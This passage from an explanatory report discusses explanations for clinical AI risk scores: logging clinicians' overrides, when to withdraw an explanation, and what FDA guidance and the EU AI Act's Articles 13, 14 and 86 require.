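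Logging can affect decisions, because a physician who expects blame for ignoring a score may hesitate to override it. Mansi and Riedl found that physicians were unsure how their usual ways of limiting legal risk would change with an AI system, and they point out that documentation and audit requests could become part of a legal case. Hospitals should tell staff who can see the log and what it is for before logging begins.

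The hospital should decide in advance when to withdraw the explanation. It should withdraw it immediately if the explanation no longer matches the model, for example after an update. It should also withdraw it if staff follow wrong scores more often with the explanation than without it, unless the benefit when scores are right clearly outweighs this harm. If hardly anyone opens the explanation, removing it makes little difference. The score can stay in use while developers repair the explanation if the score is safe on its own and the law doesn't require the explanation.

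A new model version, baseline or language model calls for repeating the check against the model and running a short version of the comprehension test. A change of colours or wording probably needs only the comprehension test.

### What US and EU rules require

US law exempts some decision-support software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, sets out the four criteria for the exemption. The criterion concerning explanations requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

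To meet it, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, users, patients and inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm and what data they used. The output should also show relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected values. Developers may need usability testing to show that this works.

The FDA gives the example of software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails because clinicians can't see which inputs it used, judge whether the training and validation data resemble their own patients, or tell which key variables influenced the recommendation. A feature-importance chart would not be enough on its own, because it would show the key variables and some of the inputs but give no information about the training and validation data.

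An explanation cannot exempt software for urgent decisions from the FDA's device rules, because the FDA considers clinicians unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's output. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis is therefore a device, however good its chart is. Decision-support software for patients is also a device. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for some non-urgent risk scores, such as one that predicts future heart problems from blood pressure, smoking and similar data, if they meet the other criteria. This would not cover a score that predicts risk over the next 24 hours.

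The European Union's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many AI medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 13*, the text now in force, requires developers to make such a system transparent enough for the organisations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover its accuracy, its limits and, where applicable, any features that help explain the output. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing the system be able to interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override it.

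Neither article requires a feature-importance chart, and displaying one doesn't show that anyone can interpret the output. A comprehension test scored against correct answers and a log of clinicians overriding wrong scores would be much better evidence of what Article 14 requires.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced*, a legal note for life-science companies, places medical devices under the later date. Systems already on the market by the applicable date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission also has until August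 2027 to specify where existing product law protects people equally well, which may reduce some of the duties for medical devices.

Patients have a narrower right under the European Commission's *Article 86*. When an organisation uses an Annex III system to make a decision that they believe significantly harms them, they are entitled to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Annex III includes emergency patient triage, but the right doesn't cover a risk model that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. If a hospital sent a patient home, a feature-importance chart with six bars would leave out what the clinician decided and why.
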